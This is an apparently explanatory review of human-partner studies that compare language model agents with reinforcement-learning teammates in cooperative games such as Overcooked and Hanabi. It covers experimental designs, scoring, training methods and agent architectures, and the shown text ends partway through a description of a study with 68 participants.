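# Human partner studies comparing language model agents with reinforcement-learning teammates

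## What these studies compare, and the games they use

In a human partner study, real people play a cooperative game with an AI partner while researchers record how well the pair does and what the person thinks of the partner. Researchers now test two kinds of partner. A reinforcement-learning teammate has learned to play from many practice games. A language model agent uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to choose, plan or explain its moves. Researchers compare the two to find out which one people do better with, and whether it is also the one they like and trust.

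A session is much like an online game with a survey attached. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) tested 114 people from an online panel. Each person read the instructions, practised preparing a dish, and then played 20 one-minute rounds in an on-screen kitchen, always alongside a chef controlled by a reinforcement-learning teammate. Partners and kitchens came in random order. After every two rounds, the player marked on a five-point scale which of the last two partners was better to play with, and by how much. The session ended with a questionnaire that left room for comments. One player wrote that some partners seemed to know to move around a person, while others got "stuck" until the person stepped aside.

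A reinforcement-learning teammate follows a policy, a rule that maps what a player observes to the action it takes. The policy is usually a small neural network, so the teammate reacts at once, but it usually cannot talk. The person has to work out from its movements what it will do next. Cooperation can go badly when the teammate learned by self-play, which means playing with copies of itself. *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates* describes a 2025 case in which a self-play partner was so rigid that people spent their effort avoiding collisions with it.

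A language model agent can take instructions and reply to them, and it already has general knowledge of kitchens, recipes and how people speak. *LLM-Powered Hierarchical Language Agent for Real-time Human-AI Coordination* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a player who asks for three chopped tomatoes, hears that they are done, and then says "one more". The partner has to work out from the earlier request that the player wants another chopped tomato.

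The drawback of using a language model is latency, the time between a change in the game and the agent's response. Liu and colleagues put the pace of play at about three actions a second, and a call to a language model at anything from seconds to minutes. At that pace, an agent that pauses for two seconds misses about six moves. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework*, measured the trade-off between speed and good decisions by having language models cook alone. Models with fewer than 20 billion parameters answered quickly but often made almost no moves that scored. Some more capable models chose well, but so late that missed orders pulled their totals below zero. Most designs deal with the delay by letting the model pick a macro action, a high-level move such as "cook the soup", which a faster program turns into single steps.

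Language model agents don't have to be slow, though. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) had language models write the entire policy as a program before the game began, so no model call delays play. In all six kitchens tested, these programs worked better with independently written partners than the trained baselines did with each other. The tests paired programs with programs, so how people would get on with such a partner is still unknown. It would also play without chatting, which removes one of the main differences between language model agents and reinforcement-learning teammates.

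### Overcooked

Most of the studies use a simplified version of the video game Overcooked that Carroll, Shah and colleagues built for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). Two chefs share a small kitchen laid out as a grid. At each timestep, each chef can move in one of four directions, stay put, or interact with whatever is in front of them. The chefs put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Each delivery earns the team 20 points, and the aim is to deliver as many soups as possible before time runs out.

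None of this is hard for one chef. The difficulty comes from having two, and the five standard kitchens vary what the pair must sort out:

- *Cramped Room* is so tight that the chefs easily bump into each other.
- *Asymmetric Advantages* puts each chef nearer to different things, so the pair gains if each does the job that suits its side.
- *Coordination Ring* is a loop, and the chefs block each other unless they agree on a direction.
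- *Forced Coordination* separates them, so neither can finish a soup alone.
- *Counter Circuit* rewards passing onions across the counter instead of carrying them the long way round.

A habit that works between two copies of a program can fail with a person. Carroll and colleagues found that self-play teammates in Asymmetric Advantages used only the top pot. When a person filled the bottom pot, the teammate stood idle, waiting for that person to deliver a soup from the top one.

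One weakness of Overcooked as a test of coordination is that both players can see everything, so they often don't need to tell each other anything. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found that many failures between separately trained agents happened because the agents met situations they hadn't seen in training. For example, if a person leaves plates on several counters, a teammate that has never seen that arrangement may stand in a corner or repeatedly pick up and put down the same onion. OvercookedV2 limits each player's view and hides some information, such as the current recipe, from one player. This makes it a better test of zero-shot coordination, which means playing well with a partner never met in training.

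Scores from different studies are rarely comparable. Liu and colleagues added chopping, deadlines and penalties for failed deliveries, and Zhang and colleagues also deduct points for missed orders. Strouse and colleagues used one-minute rounds of 300 timesteps, while *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) used four-minute rounds of 2,400 timesteps. The second game ran twice as fast, at ten steps a second instead of five, so a partner's slowness would be a greater disadvantage in it. A team score is mostly useful for comparison with other partners' scores in the same experiment. Converting points into soups also makes score differences easier to interpret. In the common version, an average lead of eight points is less than half a delivery.

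### Hanabi

Hanabi is a card game in which players hold their cards facing outwards, so each player can see every hand except their own. In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) proposed it as a test for AI because a player has to reason about what a partner knows and intends.

The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. In the two-player game each person holds five cards and does one of three things on a turn:

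- *Give a hint.* The player names a colour or a number and points out every matching card in the partner's hand. This spends one of the team's eight information tokens.
- *Discard a card.* This recovers a token, and the player draws a replacement.
- *Play a card.* If it comes next in its colour, it joins the stack. If not, the card is lost and so is one of the team's three lives.

The maximum score is 25, one point for each card on the stacks. Under the published rules, a team that loses its third life scores zero. Much of the research instead counts the cards played up to that point, so the same game might be scored as 0 or 18. *The Convention Gap* (2026) records both scores for its games between AI players.

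Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to describe every card in full, so players have to infer more from a hint than its literal content. If a player points out one red card early on, the partner may reason that nobody would spend a token on a useless card, and play it without knowing its number. Experienced players turn such inferences into conventions, shared ways of playing or signalling that work only if both partners follow them. Self-play programs also invent conventions, but often strange ones. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, which no human would immediately understand.

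The choice of game affects how the two kinds of agent compare. Hanabi is played in turns, so a language model agent can take a few seconds to think with little disadvantage, but the rules forbid open conversation. Overcooked runs in real time, so every second of delay hurts performance, though players can talk if the researchers add a chat window. How a partner ranks in one game is therefore weak evidence of how it would rank in the other.

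### Score, preference and trust

The studies measure team score, preference and trust. Team score is the game's shared reward for the human and AI pair, or a stand-in such as the number of steps to completion. Preference is which partner the player would rather have, measured either as a choice between partners or as a rating of each. Trust is a questionnaire rating of how far the player trusts the partner. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) measures preference and trust separately, using statements such as "I would like to collaborate with this AI in future Overcooked tasks" for preference and "I trusted the AI agent in making good decisions" for trust.

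Score, preference and trust can each favor a different partner, even when the player answers carefully. In an invented example, a player cooks with a red, a green and a blue partner. Red is fast and silent but keeps barging into the player, and the pair delivers nine soups for 180 points. Green chats, steps aside and helps deliver seven soups for 140 points. Blue only fetches dishes and never makes a mistake, and the pair delivers six soups for 120 points. The player picks green for another game but gives blue the highest trust rating because its next move is always predictable.

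In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) had people play with a hand-written, rule-based partner and a learned one, without knowing which was which. The scores showed no statistical difference, but people clearly preferred the rule-based partner and generally viewed the learned one negatively. Strouse and colleagues compared two learned partners in Overcooked. The number of deliveries did not differ significantly, but players preferred the partner that had trained with a model that imitated human play.

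A trust rating also doesn't measure what players do with that trust. Reliance, meaning what a player does with the partner's suggestions or work, must be measured separately. So must over-reliance, which means following the partner when the player's own choice would have been better.

### Who plays with whom

In a within-subject design, every participant plays with every partner. Researchers can then compare partners using the same person's results, which matters when some participants have played Overcooked for years and others have never seen it. They can also ask participants which partner they preferred. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) used this design with 73 people, who each played one round with each of six partners. However, participants improve with practice, which gives later partners an advantage. Randomising the order spreads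 this advantage across the partners but doesn't remove it from any single session.

In a between-subject design, each participant plays with only one partner. Carroll and colleagues divided 60 people among three partners this way. Experience with one partner can't affect play with another, but differences between people add noise, and participants can't say which partner they preferred. Some studies combine between-subject and within-subject designs. In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, each person played with all three partners but in only one of three kitchens.

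Testing with people is slow and expensive, so researchers often use a human proxy, a program that stands in for a human player. Carroll and colleagues made theirs from recordings of people playing together, roughly 16 games per kitchen. They trained a network to predict the action a person took in each situation, and built the test proxy from recordings they had not used to train the partners. The proxy sometimes got stuck walking into the other chef, so they added a rule that made it take a random step. A more serious limitation is that the proxy never learns. When real people took its place, the partner trained with human data still did better overall, but by a smaller margin. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people had adapted to the other partners' awkward play.

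The word "proxy" also covers programs that are much less human-like. In *Efficient Human-AI Coordination via Preparatory Language-based Convention*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used hand-written partners that strongly favour one job, such as placing onions or delivering soup. These partners are useful for testing whether an agent can adjust to an inflexible teammate, but they don't model how people play.

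### Three grades of evidence

The strongest evidence on which kind of partner suits people better comes from *direct comparisons*, the few experiments in which people play with both kinds. In Guan and colleagues' experiment, 12 volunteers with little experience of Overcooked played three rounds per kitchen with a language model partner and with each of three reinforcement-learning teammates. The volunteers could talk to the language model partner before each round but not to the others, so any difference in score may come from the planning conversation, the play, or both.

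*Single-type studies* also use human participants, but all the AI partners are of one type. Strouse and colleagues compared reinforcement-learning teammates with each other, and Liu and colleagues compared language model agents with each other. These studies can show what makes a partner of that type better or worse, but they cannot rank the two types. Comparing the best partners from separate experiments does not help much, because the kitchens, scoring rules and participants all differ.

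*Proxy tests* use no people. They are cheap and easy to repeat, and many of the claims that language model agents beat trained teammates come from them. *ProAgent* (2024) reports an average improvement of more than 10% over the best earlier method when its language model agent played with human proxies. The partners in these tests do not always imitate people, however. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) averages its scores over six partner programs, only one of which imitates people, so the result mostly describes play with other trained agents.

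*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) found that the partner that did better in simulation did worse with people. The task was to build a structure from coloured pieces, with each partner seeing only its own view of the target. In simulation, two reinforcement-learning policies playing together finished all ten trials, in five steps on average, while two language model planners finished six. Five graduate students then tried the task with a robot. All five finished with the language model partner, but only one finished with the reinforcement-learning partner, and the other four gave up in frustration. With only five participants, the human test was a pilot.

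## Preparing the reinforcement-learning partner

An agent trained in self-play practices only with copies of itself. This approach has produced programs that beat experts at Go and StarCraft, but Carroll and colleagues use two tiny games to explain why it can fail in a shared kitchen. In the competitive game, the program plans for the worst and takes the branch that should earn it 3 points, and it gets 7 if the opponent blunders. In the cooperative game, the program doesn't allow for a partner's mistakes, so it takes the branch that leads to 8 points if the partner makes the matching choice. If the partner doesn't, both get 1, the worst result in the game.

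A partner trained by self-play may fail to coordinate with a human without having made a mistake. Two chefs who meet head-on can get past each other in two equally good ways, but self-play settles on one of them. The agent trains with a copy of itself that has the same habit, so it is never penalised for having learned only that one.

### Clashing conventions and unfamiliar situations

Some failures happen without a clash of conventions. Gessler and colleagues describe an agent that stalls when a person leaves plates on several counters. The agent can still carry out every step of making a soup, but it has never practised from that arrangement.

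To find out how much of the trouble comes from unfamiliar situations, Gessler and colleagues trained ten self-play agents separately in each standard kitchen, then paired them with each other. The agents averaged 214 points with their own copies and 96 with the others in Coordination Ring, and 163 and 59 in Counter Circuit. The researchers then trained new agents whose practice games began from situations collected in games between different agents. Each new agent still practised only with its own copy, so no two could settle on a shared convention, but their scores with each other rose to 198 in Coordination Ring and 140 in Counter Circuit.

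Much of the failure therefore came from unfamiliar situations. Some of it remained in Coordination Ring, the kitchen where the chefs have to agree on a direction. Agents there still scored 71 points less with each other than with their own copies, a difference of more than three soups.

These tests used no people, so good scores don't guarantee good play with a person. Separately trained agents can share a habit that people lack. In the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen, the separately trained agents scored 278 both with their copies and with each other. But in the same kitchen, Carroll and colleagues' self-play teammate stood idle because a person had filled the "wrong" pot.

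Conventions matter more in the new kitchens in OvercookedV2. When only one chef can see the recipe, self-play agents develop private signals, such as putting a certain ingredient on the middle counter. An unfamiliar partner doesn't understand the signal, so the pair may repeatedly deliver the wrong soup. In one such kitchen, self-play agents averaged 145 points with copies of themselves and −81 with other self-play agents. Training from more varied situations raised the second score only to −55.

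### Fictitious Co-Play

One remedy is to train the agent with a model that imitates a human, built from recordings in the same way as a human proxy. Carroll and colleagues started the agent in self-play and gradually shifted it to playing with this kind of model. The method needs recordings for every kitchen, which are slow and costly to collect.

*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* introduced Fictitious Co-Play, which replaces the recordings with a varied pool of artificial partners. The researchers first trained 32 self-play agents, each from a different random starting point so that they could arrive at different conventions. They saved three versions of each agent: the untrained beginner, a half-trained version that earned about 50% of the final reward, and the finished expert. The resulting pool of 96 partners required no more training than the 32 experts alone.

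They then trained a new agent to score as highly as possible with partners drawn at random from the pool. Such an agent is called a best response to the pool. The partners were frozen, meaning they no longer learned, so the new agent had to adjust to them.

Performance depended heavily on including the unfinished versions in training. With a human proxy, the full method averaged 10.6 deliveries a game, against 4.7 for a version trained only with finished experts. With untrained partners, which act more or less at random, the averages were 8.6 and 1.0. An agent trained only with experts is poorly prepared to play with a beginner, and many participants in these studies are beginners. Increasing the pool from four self-play agents to 32 raised deliveries with the proxy from 8.4 to 10.6, but larger pools added little.

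The test with 114 people compared Fictitious Co-Play with three other training methods: plain self-play, training 32 agents by having them play with each other, and training with an imitated human. It also included the version of Fictitious Co-Play without unfinished partners. Participants earned ten cents per dish, and their average bonus of $6.74 equals about three dishes per one-minute round. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play partner delivered significantly more dishes than teams with any other partner, and teams with the plain self-play partner delivered the fewest.

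People also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play partner to each of the others, though the preference over the one that had practised with an imitated human was only narrowly significant (p = 0.047). The game records suggest a reason for the higher scores. In kitchens with two pots, people and the Fictitious Co-Play partner used both about equally, while the other partners strongly favoured one.

### Maximum-entropy population training

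Self-play agents trained from different random starting points can still end up behaving alike. Thirty-two of them might all learn to circle the kitchen clockwise, for example. In *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021) therefore reward the pool of agents for variety.

Their measure uses the pool's average policy, which is the probability of each action in a given situation, averaged across the agents. The entropy of this policy is high when the pool spreads its choices over many actions and zero when every agent always takes the same one. In training, an agent that takes action *a* receives the game reward plus a bonus of −α log *p*(*a*), where *p*(*a*) is the action's average probability in the pool and α sets the weight of the bonus. The bonus is zero for an action that the whole pool always takes, about 0.7α for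 one it takes half the time, and about 2.3α for one it takes a tenth of the time.

The second change is to how often the final agent practises with each partner. An agent that practises equally with all of them can raise its average score by doing very well with the easy ones and neglecting the rest. Zhao and colleagues rank the partners by how badly the agent currently scores with them, and choose the hardest ones more often. With three partners and the simplest weighting, the hardest would appear in half the games, the middle one in a third and the easiest in a sixth.

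The entropy bonus can't distinguish a human habit from a merely odd one. For example, one agent in the varied pool dropped onions in random places. Zhao and colleagues prove a minimum level of performance with a person, but the proof assumes that some partner in the pool plays almost as that person does, and the method doesn't ensure this.

CoMeDi, the method in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, seeks variety more directly by training each new partner to do badly with the existing ones. Too much of this training produces partners that sabotage the game with any unfamiliar partner, so the method adds a training step to prevent it. Of the four agents that 25 people played with in Coordination Ring, only CoMeDi beat the average score that people reached with an expert human partner.

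### Hidden-utility self-play

All the partners in these pools are trained to score points, but people may have other goals as well. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, built a kitchen that accepts both onion soup and tomato soup, with the tomatoes further away. Onion soup is more efficient, so every partner in a Fictitious Co-Play pool learned to make only that. When a person started a tomato soup, the teammate trained with that pool added onions to the pot and ruined the soup.

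Hidden-utility self-play adds partners with preferences of their own:

1. The researchers list events in the game, such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup, and give each a random weight. The weighted sum becomes one partner's private reward.
2. They train that partner to maximise its private reward alongside a second agent that pursues the ordinary score.
3. After repeating this many times, they count how often each event occurs in each partner's games and keep a set whose counts differ widely.
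4. They combine these partners with an equal number from maximum-entropy training, then train the final agent with the combined pool of 36.

The resulting teammate scored 278 points in the two-soup kitchen with a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in the pot, compared with 16 for Fictitious Co-Play and 20 for maximum-entropy training. The method was designed for partners like this script, so a test with people is better evidence of its general value.

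Yu and colleagues recruited 60 volunteers and split them into five groups, one for each kitchen. The volunteers first played freely and ranked the partners by how helpful they were, and the hidden-utility partner was the clear favourite. When they then played for as many points as possible, it did about as well as the others in Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring, and better in Counter Circuit. In a larger kitchen with several orders and three pots, it averaged 383 points against 317 to 324 for the others, partly because it used a middle pot that the others tended to ignore. Free play suits this method because it lets people act on their preferences. The method's theory also covers only partners with fixed habits, whereas people change their play as they get to know a teammate.

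### Generative models of partners

A pool of 36 partners gives the agent only 36 ways of playing to learn from. In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) instead train a model that can produce new partners on demand. An encoder condenses a player's style in a recorded game into a short list of numbers. A decoder uses those numbers and the game so far to predict the player's next action. After training, the researchers can choose new numbers at random, and the decoder will play in the corresponding style. The final agent practises with a new partner in every game.

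The recordings can come from a pool of artificial partners, from people, or from both. In the combined version, Liang and colleagues train the model on artificial partners, then adjust it with a small set of human games. They also encode those human games, find the average style, and draw most new partners from around it to concentrate practice on styles that people use.

In the human test, 80 people recruited online played one-minute rounds with nine partners in random order. The two kitchens were Counter Circuit and Multi-strategy Counter, a harder version with both onions and tomatoes. In the table, "direct" means the agent practised with the original partners, and "generated" means it practised with partners from a model trained on the original partners' games. In the imitated-human row, the model learned from recordings of people.

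| Source of practice partners | Counter Circuit, direct | Counter Circuit, generated | Multi-strategy Counter, direct | Multi-strategy Counter, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | 26 | 58 | 34 | 65 |
| CoMeDi | 57 | 72 | 27 | 35 |
| Maximum-entropy training | 76 | 81 | 64 | 88 |
| Imitated humans | 54 | 60 | 85 | 78 |

The combined version did best, with 91 points in Counter Circuit and 93 in Multi-strategy Counter. Generated partners usually helped, but not always. The five-point gain over maximum-entropy training in Counter Circuit was worth only a quarter of a soup and wasn't statistically significant. In Multi-strategy Counter, the combined version's lead over practice with imitated humans wasn't significant either, so that simple method, which uses human recordings, remains competitive there.

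A generative model also lacks strategies that are missing from the partners it was trained on. No partner in the CoMeDi pool used tomatoes in Multi-strategy Counter, so the generated partners didn't either, and scores stayed low.

### Varying the kitchen as well

Each of these teammates trains for one kitchen at a time. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* varies the kitchen and the partner together. The researchers trained six self-play agents across thousands of randomly generated kitchens and saved early, middle and late versions of each. A final agent then trained with these frozen partners, again in changing kitchens. It also had to predict what the kitchen would look like one step later, which is hard to do without anticipating the partner's move.

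The final agent learned to adjust to its partner's skill. In one situation in Coordination Ring, the agent is holding an onion, one pot contains two onions, and a nearer pot contains one. With a well-trained partner, the agent usually drops its onion in the nearer pot, since the partner is likely to bring the next one. With a weak partner, it tends to walk to the fuller pot and complete that soup itself.

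Each of the 73 participants played in one of two kitchens, Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring, in rounds of 200 timesteps. The new agent had never trained in either kitchen. Four of its five rivals, including Fictitious Co-Play and maximum-entropy training, had trained in the kitchen where they were tested. The new agent still earned a significantly higher average score than all five, and people rated it as more adaptive, less frustrating and less often in the way. The study covered only two kitchens and one short round with each partner, so the result mostly reflects how well a person and an agent play together when they first meet.

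The fifth rival agent trained in self-play across many kitchens rather than just one. Earlier work had found that this variety alone can make a self-play agent a good partner for people. "Self-play" can therefore describe both a much more flexible teammate and a weak one that knows one routine in one kitchen, though the test with people did not include the weak kind.

### What makes a fair baseline

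Plain self-play ranked last in Strouse and colleagues' study with 114 participants. A language model agent that beats a teammate trained this way might still lose to one trained with Fictitious Co-Play or a later method. Such a result is weak evidence about reinforcement-learning teammates in general, so the first thing to check in any comparison is how the teammate was trained.

The same method can produce very different teammates, so its name alone is not enough to describe the partner. When Yu and colleagues retrained earlier methods with the same training time and pool size as their own, the retrained agents scored far higher than the published ones. In Counter Circuit with a human proxy, the best published result was about 55 points, while the retrained versions of Fictitious Co-Play and maximum-entropy training reached roughly 95 and 110. A new agent that scored 80 would have looked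 like a clear advance over the published result but trailed both retrained methods.

Fictitious Co-Play trailed maximum-entropy training by only about 15 points in that test, but by 50 when Liang and colleagues tested both with people in the same kitchen. They built their Fictitious Co-Play pool from eight self-play agents instead of 32. Pool size alone probably doesn't explain the low score, since in the original study an agent trained with a pool built from eight agents made 9.1 deliveries with the proxy, against 10.6 with the full pool. Differences in the rest of the training, or between people and proxies, may matter more.

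Even a strong recent method can do badly when another team implements it. In *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026) tested four partners with 36 people in Coordination Ring. The hidden-utility teammate averaged 40.5 points, below the 51 of a program that imitated other trained agents. A partner trained with a maximum-entropy method averaged 53, and the new agent, which adapts by consulting records of earlier rounds with the same partner, averaged 63.5. Participants played eight rounds in a row with each partner, which gave the new agent time to use its records. A single round with each would have removed much of its advantage.

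A fair test needs a teammate that has practised with varied partners and scores about as well as other researchers' agents trained with the same method. The study should also report which kitchens each agent trained in and how long people played with each one. A label such as "PPO" is not enough, because Carroll and colleagues used that learning algorithm to train both their self-play agent and the more successful teammate that practised with a model imitating human play.

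## Preparing the language model partner

A language model agent doesn't need thousands of practice games to learn what a kitchen is for, but its designers have to make it act quickly enough. In Liu and colleagues' version of Overcooked, the AI chef makes 2.5 moves a second, or 3.5 on the fastest map, and a finished soup left in the pot for 25 seconds catches fire. If the model answers late, the team loses moves, and the answer may be out of date because the person has kept playing.

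### Thinking while the game moves on

This problem doesn't show up in many tests of language model agents, because the game pauses until the model answers. For *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) built three games that don't pause: a road-crossing game, Snake, and a version of Overcooked with a scripted partner. They measured time in tokens, the word fragments a model writes, and advanced the game one step each time the model had written a set number of them. If the model hadn't chosen a move by then, its chef in Overcooked stood still.

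An agent that reasoned at length before acting averaged 0.92 across the three games, on a scale from 0 to 1, at the slowest speed, where each step lasted 32,000 tokens. When each step lasted only 4,000 tokens, its average fell to 0.05. A second agent used a model that answers without long reasoning, so it kept up at every speed, but its average dropped from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder. Cutting a reasoning model off at the time limit didn't help, because it usually hadn't reached a decision.

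Wen and colleagues got better results by running two models at once. One reasoned without interruption, while the other read that unfinished reasoning and chose a move before each step ended. The pair's average score fell only from 0.90 to 0.58 as the games sped up, so latency still lowers scores when a fast and a slow model run together, but by less.

The other solution is to do the thinking before the game. Chirra and colleagues' agents, which write their whole policy as a program, work this way. So does the agent in *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration*, which prepares in a loop:

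1. A language model writes two sets of if-then rules, one to predict what the partner will do and one to choose a response.
2. The model turns the rules into code, and the code plays a test game with a partner.
3. If the new rules score at least as well as the best earlier version, they replace it.
4. The model reads a record of the game, picks out a rule that caused trouble, and suggests a correction for the next round.

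The finished rules run without the model, which cuts latency during play by 97.1%. But the agent can respond to a partner only in ways its rules already cover. Wen and colleagues also had a model write code to control its moves. This worked well in the road-crossing game, but in Snake and Overcooked it did worse than having the model choose the moves directly. However, their model had to write its code during the game, without rounds of testing and correction.

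The two designs that researchers have studied most closely with people both run a language model during play and use something faster to move the chef in the meantime.

### The Hierarchical Language Agent

Liu and colleagues' Hierarchical Language Agent divides the work between a large language model, a small one and a script. When the player types or speaks a request, the agent handles it as follows:

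1. Both models receive the request at the same moment.
2. The small model, a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, immediately picks a macro action based on the player's own words. It has 21 to choose from, such as "chop lettuce" or "serve Bob soup".
3. The large model, GPT-3.5, works out what the player meant. For example, it turns "cook the first soup on the orders" into the name of that soup. The small model then uses this clearer version.
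4. The script finds a path through the kitchen and carries out the macro action move by move.
5. The large model checks from time to time whether the agent has fulfilled the request, and writes chat messages to the player.

The small model's first guess is usually good enough. In the scored games with people, 84% of its immediate choices matched the choices it made after the large model had interpreted the request.

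On its own, though, the small model often picks poor actions, so the agent combines the model's probabilities with a hand-written estimate of how useful each action is. It chooses the macro action with the highest value of log *P* + α*V*, where *P* is the probability that the small model gives the action and *V* is the action's estimated usefulness. The researchers set *V* at 0 for an action that no order needs, 0.5 for chopping a needed ingredient, 0.6 for putting out a fire, and up to 1 for serving a soup whose order is about to expire. The weight α is small while the player is waiting for the agent to meet a request, and larger once the agent has met it.

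In a hypothetical example, a player has asked for a chopped tomato that no order needs. The small model gives a probability of 0.6 to chopping the tomato and 0.1 to serving an urgent soup. *V* is 0 for chopping and 0.9 for serving. If α is 1, the totals are about −0.5 for chopping and −1.4 for serving, so the agent chops the tomato. If α is 5, they are −0.5 and 2.2, so the agent serves the soup. The agent therefore follows the player's request while it is open, and otherwise relies on the researchers' idea of good play.

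Liu and colleagues built versions of the agent with one part missing to see what each part contributed. Without the script, the small model had to choose every step, and the agent got stuck in a corner and missed every order. The other two versions kept the script but used only one of the models. In a test with 15 typical messages from a player, the full agent took 1.07 seconds on average to choose a macro action. The version with only the small model took 2.30 seconds, and the one with only the large model took 4.16.

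The full agent was faster than the small model alone because the small model, when working alone, also had to read the orders and write the chat messages. In the full agent, it only had to choose an action.

Liu and colleagues also report a latency of 0.08 seconds per move for the full agent. This figure is the wait for a macro action averaged over the moves that follow it, so a player would notice a pause of about a second and then a run of quick steps.

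#### The study with 60 volunteers

Liu and colleagues tested the full agent and the two single-model versions with 60 volunteers, 15 on each of four maps. The volunteers first played practice games with all three partners, then one scored 100-second game with each. They could talk to every partner, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of chat on scores.

| Partner | Ring | Partition | Bottleneck | Quick |
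|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 114.4 | 100.3 | 130.3 | 117.2 |
| Small model only | 92.5 | 57.7 | 103.8 | 71.2 |
| Large model only | 80.9 | 33.0 | 102.4 | 60.8 |

The full agent had the highest average score on every map. Each soup earned 15 or 20 points, so the full agent's 46-point lead over the small model on Quick was worth two or three soups. Quick has more orders at once and faster movement, which makes delays more harmful. The lead was almost as large on Partition, where a wall separates the chefs and neither can finish an order alone, so a person can't make up for a slow partner by doing its work. A pot caught fire in nearly half the Partition games with the large model alone, but in none with the full agent.

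Response times in the scored games averaged 0.97 seconds for the full agent, 3.03 for the small model alone and 6.90 for the large model alone. During practice, the large model alone averaged 9.20. The models ran on remote computers, and participants' internet connections varied, so the same partner could be noticeably slower for one person than for another. The models are now several generations old, so these times don't apply to a partner built today.

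Volunteers also preferred the full agent. After the scored games, the share who ranked it above the large model alone was 50 percentage points higher than the share who ranked it below. They also rated its messages more accurate and more consistent with its actions.

Besides delay, the partners differed in how much help they got from the hand-written usefulness scores. The small model working alone couldn't tell when it had met a request, so it always used the low value of α and got less help from the scores. In one test it kept making a soup that no customer had ordered because the player had asked for it at the start. The large model working alone got no help from the scores because GPT-3.5 didn't supply the probabilities that the formula needs. When Liu and colleagues asked it to write its own estimates, its response time rose to 6.23 seconds and it played worse. Part of the full agent's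 lead may therefore come from better use of the scores.

In a separate test of 30 difficult requests, the full agent carried out all ten that named a quantity or a specific dish, nine of ten hints such as "Bob Soup is about to timeout!", and seven of ten ambiguous requests such as "one more please". The small model alone managed only three of the ambiguous requests, while the large model alone managed seven but took longer. When the full agent failed, the large model had misread the request, as when it took "Why are we always short of tomatoes?" as a remark that called for no action.

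#### A partner that can't be asked

The Hierarchical Language Agent performs best when the player tells it what to do. In *DPMT*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested it without chat on three of the same maps. Their own agent, also called DPMT, watches the player and infers how well they know the game, which jobs they tend to do, and what they will do next. It passes these inferences to a small, fast model that picks the macro actions.

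In the first test, a human player followed a fixed strategy. DPMT averaged 101 points on Bottleneck, where the chefs easily block each other, and the silent Hierarchical Language Agent averaged 60. The gap was smaller on Ring (121 against 99) and Quick (104 against 87). In a second test, 30 participants played however they liked. On average, they rated DPMT just above 4 out of 5 on each map, and the silent agent between 2.8 and 3.2. The comparison puts the older agent at a disadvantage because it was built around conversation, but it does show that a partner that receives no instructions needs another way to work out what the person is doing.

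### DPT-Agent

Zhang and colleagues built DPT-Agent to work without instructions. The name comes from dual process theory, the idea in psychology that people have a fast, intuitive way of thinking and a slow, deliberate one. The agent's fast part contains a finite-state machine, a set of hand-written rules that choose the next job based on the current situation. By default, it works on the order that will expire soonest. Another script plans the route and makes the moves, so the chef can play a whole game without a language model.

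The language model works in the background and influences the machine in three ways:

1. It reads the record of the game so far and writes a short note on the partner's habits, such as which ingredients the person likes to prepare.
2. It reviews what has gone wrong, such as burnt beef or a missed order, and writes guidelines for the rest of the game.
3. It turns the note and the guidelines into code that changes what the machine does next. Each piece of code pairs a condition with a job, for example "if fewer than three portions of beef are ready or cooking, prepare beef".

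The machine does these jobs first and then returns to its default rules. The model can't redesign the machine. Zhang and colleagues judged that current models might struggle to write a valid machine, and they list the approach's limited flexibility as a weakness.

In one test game, the agent adapted to a partner programmed to prepare only beef. About 20 seconds in, the language model wrote that the partner kept passing cooked beef across the counter, so the agent should handle the lettuce and bread and put the burgers together.

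A slow answer does much less harm in this design, because the machine keeps working while the model produces it. In tests with scripted partners, the reasoning model o3-mini took more than 30 seconds to respond on its highest setting. With ReAct and Reflexion, two common ways of organising a language model agent, it lost more than 40 points a game and contributed nothing to any completed order. As part of DPT-Agent, it averaged 55 points.

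#### The study with 68 participants

Zhang and colleagues recruited 71 university students and excluded three who had barely taken part or whose data were incomplete. Of the remaining 68, 36 played on a map called New Counter Circuit and 32 on one called New Asymmetric Advantages. Each participant played two games of about two minutes with each of four partners, in random order. The partners wore hats of different colours, but participants didn't know how the partners differed. Burgers were worth 15 to 25 points, and the team lost 10 points for each missed order or wrong delivery.

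The four partners were DPT-Agent, a version of it that didn't infer the human's habits, and agents based on ReAct and Reflexion. In ReAct, a model writes down its reasoning before it chooses an action. Reflexion adds written reflections on earlier failures. All four partners used GPT-4o-mini, a fairly quick model, and a finite-state machine.

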